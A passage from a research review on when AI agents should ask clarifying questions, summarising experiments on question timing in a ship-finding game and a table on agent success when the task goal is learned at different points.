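Without the rule, Llama-4-Scout tended to ask all its questions at the beginning. Human players and GPT-5 asked several early but saved others for later, and asked only about eight per game. With the rule, Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o also spread their questions out.

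The two models played much better with this rule and two other aids, which helped them choose informative questions and good shots. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the ships without wasting shots, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 and GPT-4o's from 0.45 to 0.78. GPT-5 scored 0.72 without help. Because all three aids contributed, these figures do not show how much of the gain came from better timing.

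Better questions alone raised the scores of Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o only slightly, by less than 0.03, apparently because the models did not turn the answers into good shots. As in the cooking test, the benefit of asking depended on how the assistant used the answer.

### Asking before or after the shared steps

No published experiment appears to directly compare preparing first with asking first. In such a test, the same assistant would do the same job, asking about the goal either before or after the steps that are useful for every likely goal.

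The closest evidence comes from the experiment in which Gulati and colleagues supplied missing information at fixed points in a task, and the agents could not ask for it sooner. This table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded when the missing information was about the goal.

| When the agent learned the goal | Tasks with software tools (MCP-Atlas) | Code repair (SWE-Bench Pro) |
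|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The results combine those from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, plus DeepSeek V3.2 for the software-tool tasks. Those tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so "10% of the way through" meant after the first or second action.

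In code repair, learning the goal late was still much better than never learning it. This contradicts the paper's summary, which states that late clarification is worse than none. Late clarification may have helped because some early work, such as reading the existing code, is useful for many different repairs, or because some repairs took only one action, so all five delays were equivalent in those cases. The results cover only 18 combinations of task and model for the software tools and 21 for code repair, so differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance.

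A third set of tasks, which simulated office work, was too hard to show any effect of timing. The agents succeeded in only 20% of cases even when the instructions stated the goal from the start.

None of these agents was preparing as in the pie example. They did not know more information was coming, and nobody told them to do the shared steps first or leave the goal-dependent choices open. The experiment therefore measures what happens when an agent that is already guessing learns the goal late. An agent that spent the same time on shared steps could lose much less from learning it late.

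The simulation by Cohn, Durfee and Singh comes closer to testing the value of preparation. But every agent that asked did so at the start, so the simulation compared what agents did while waiting for an answer, not when they asked.
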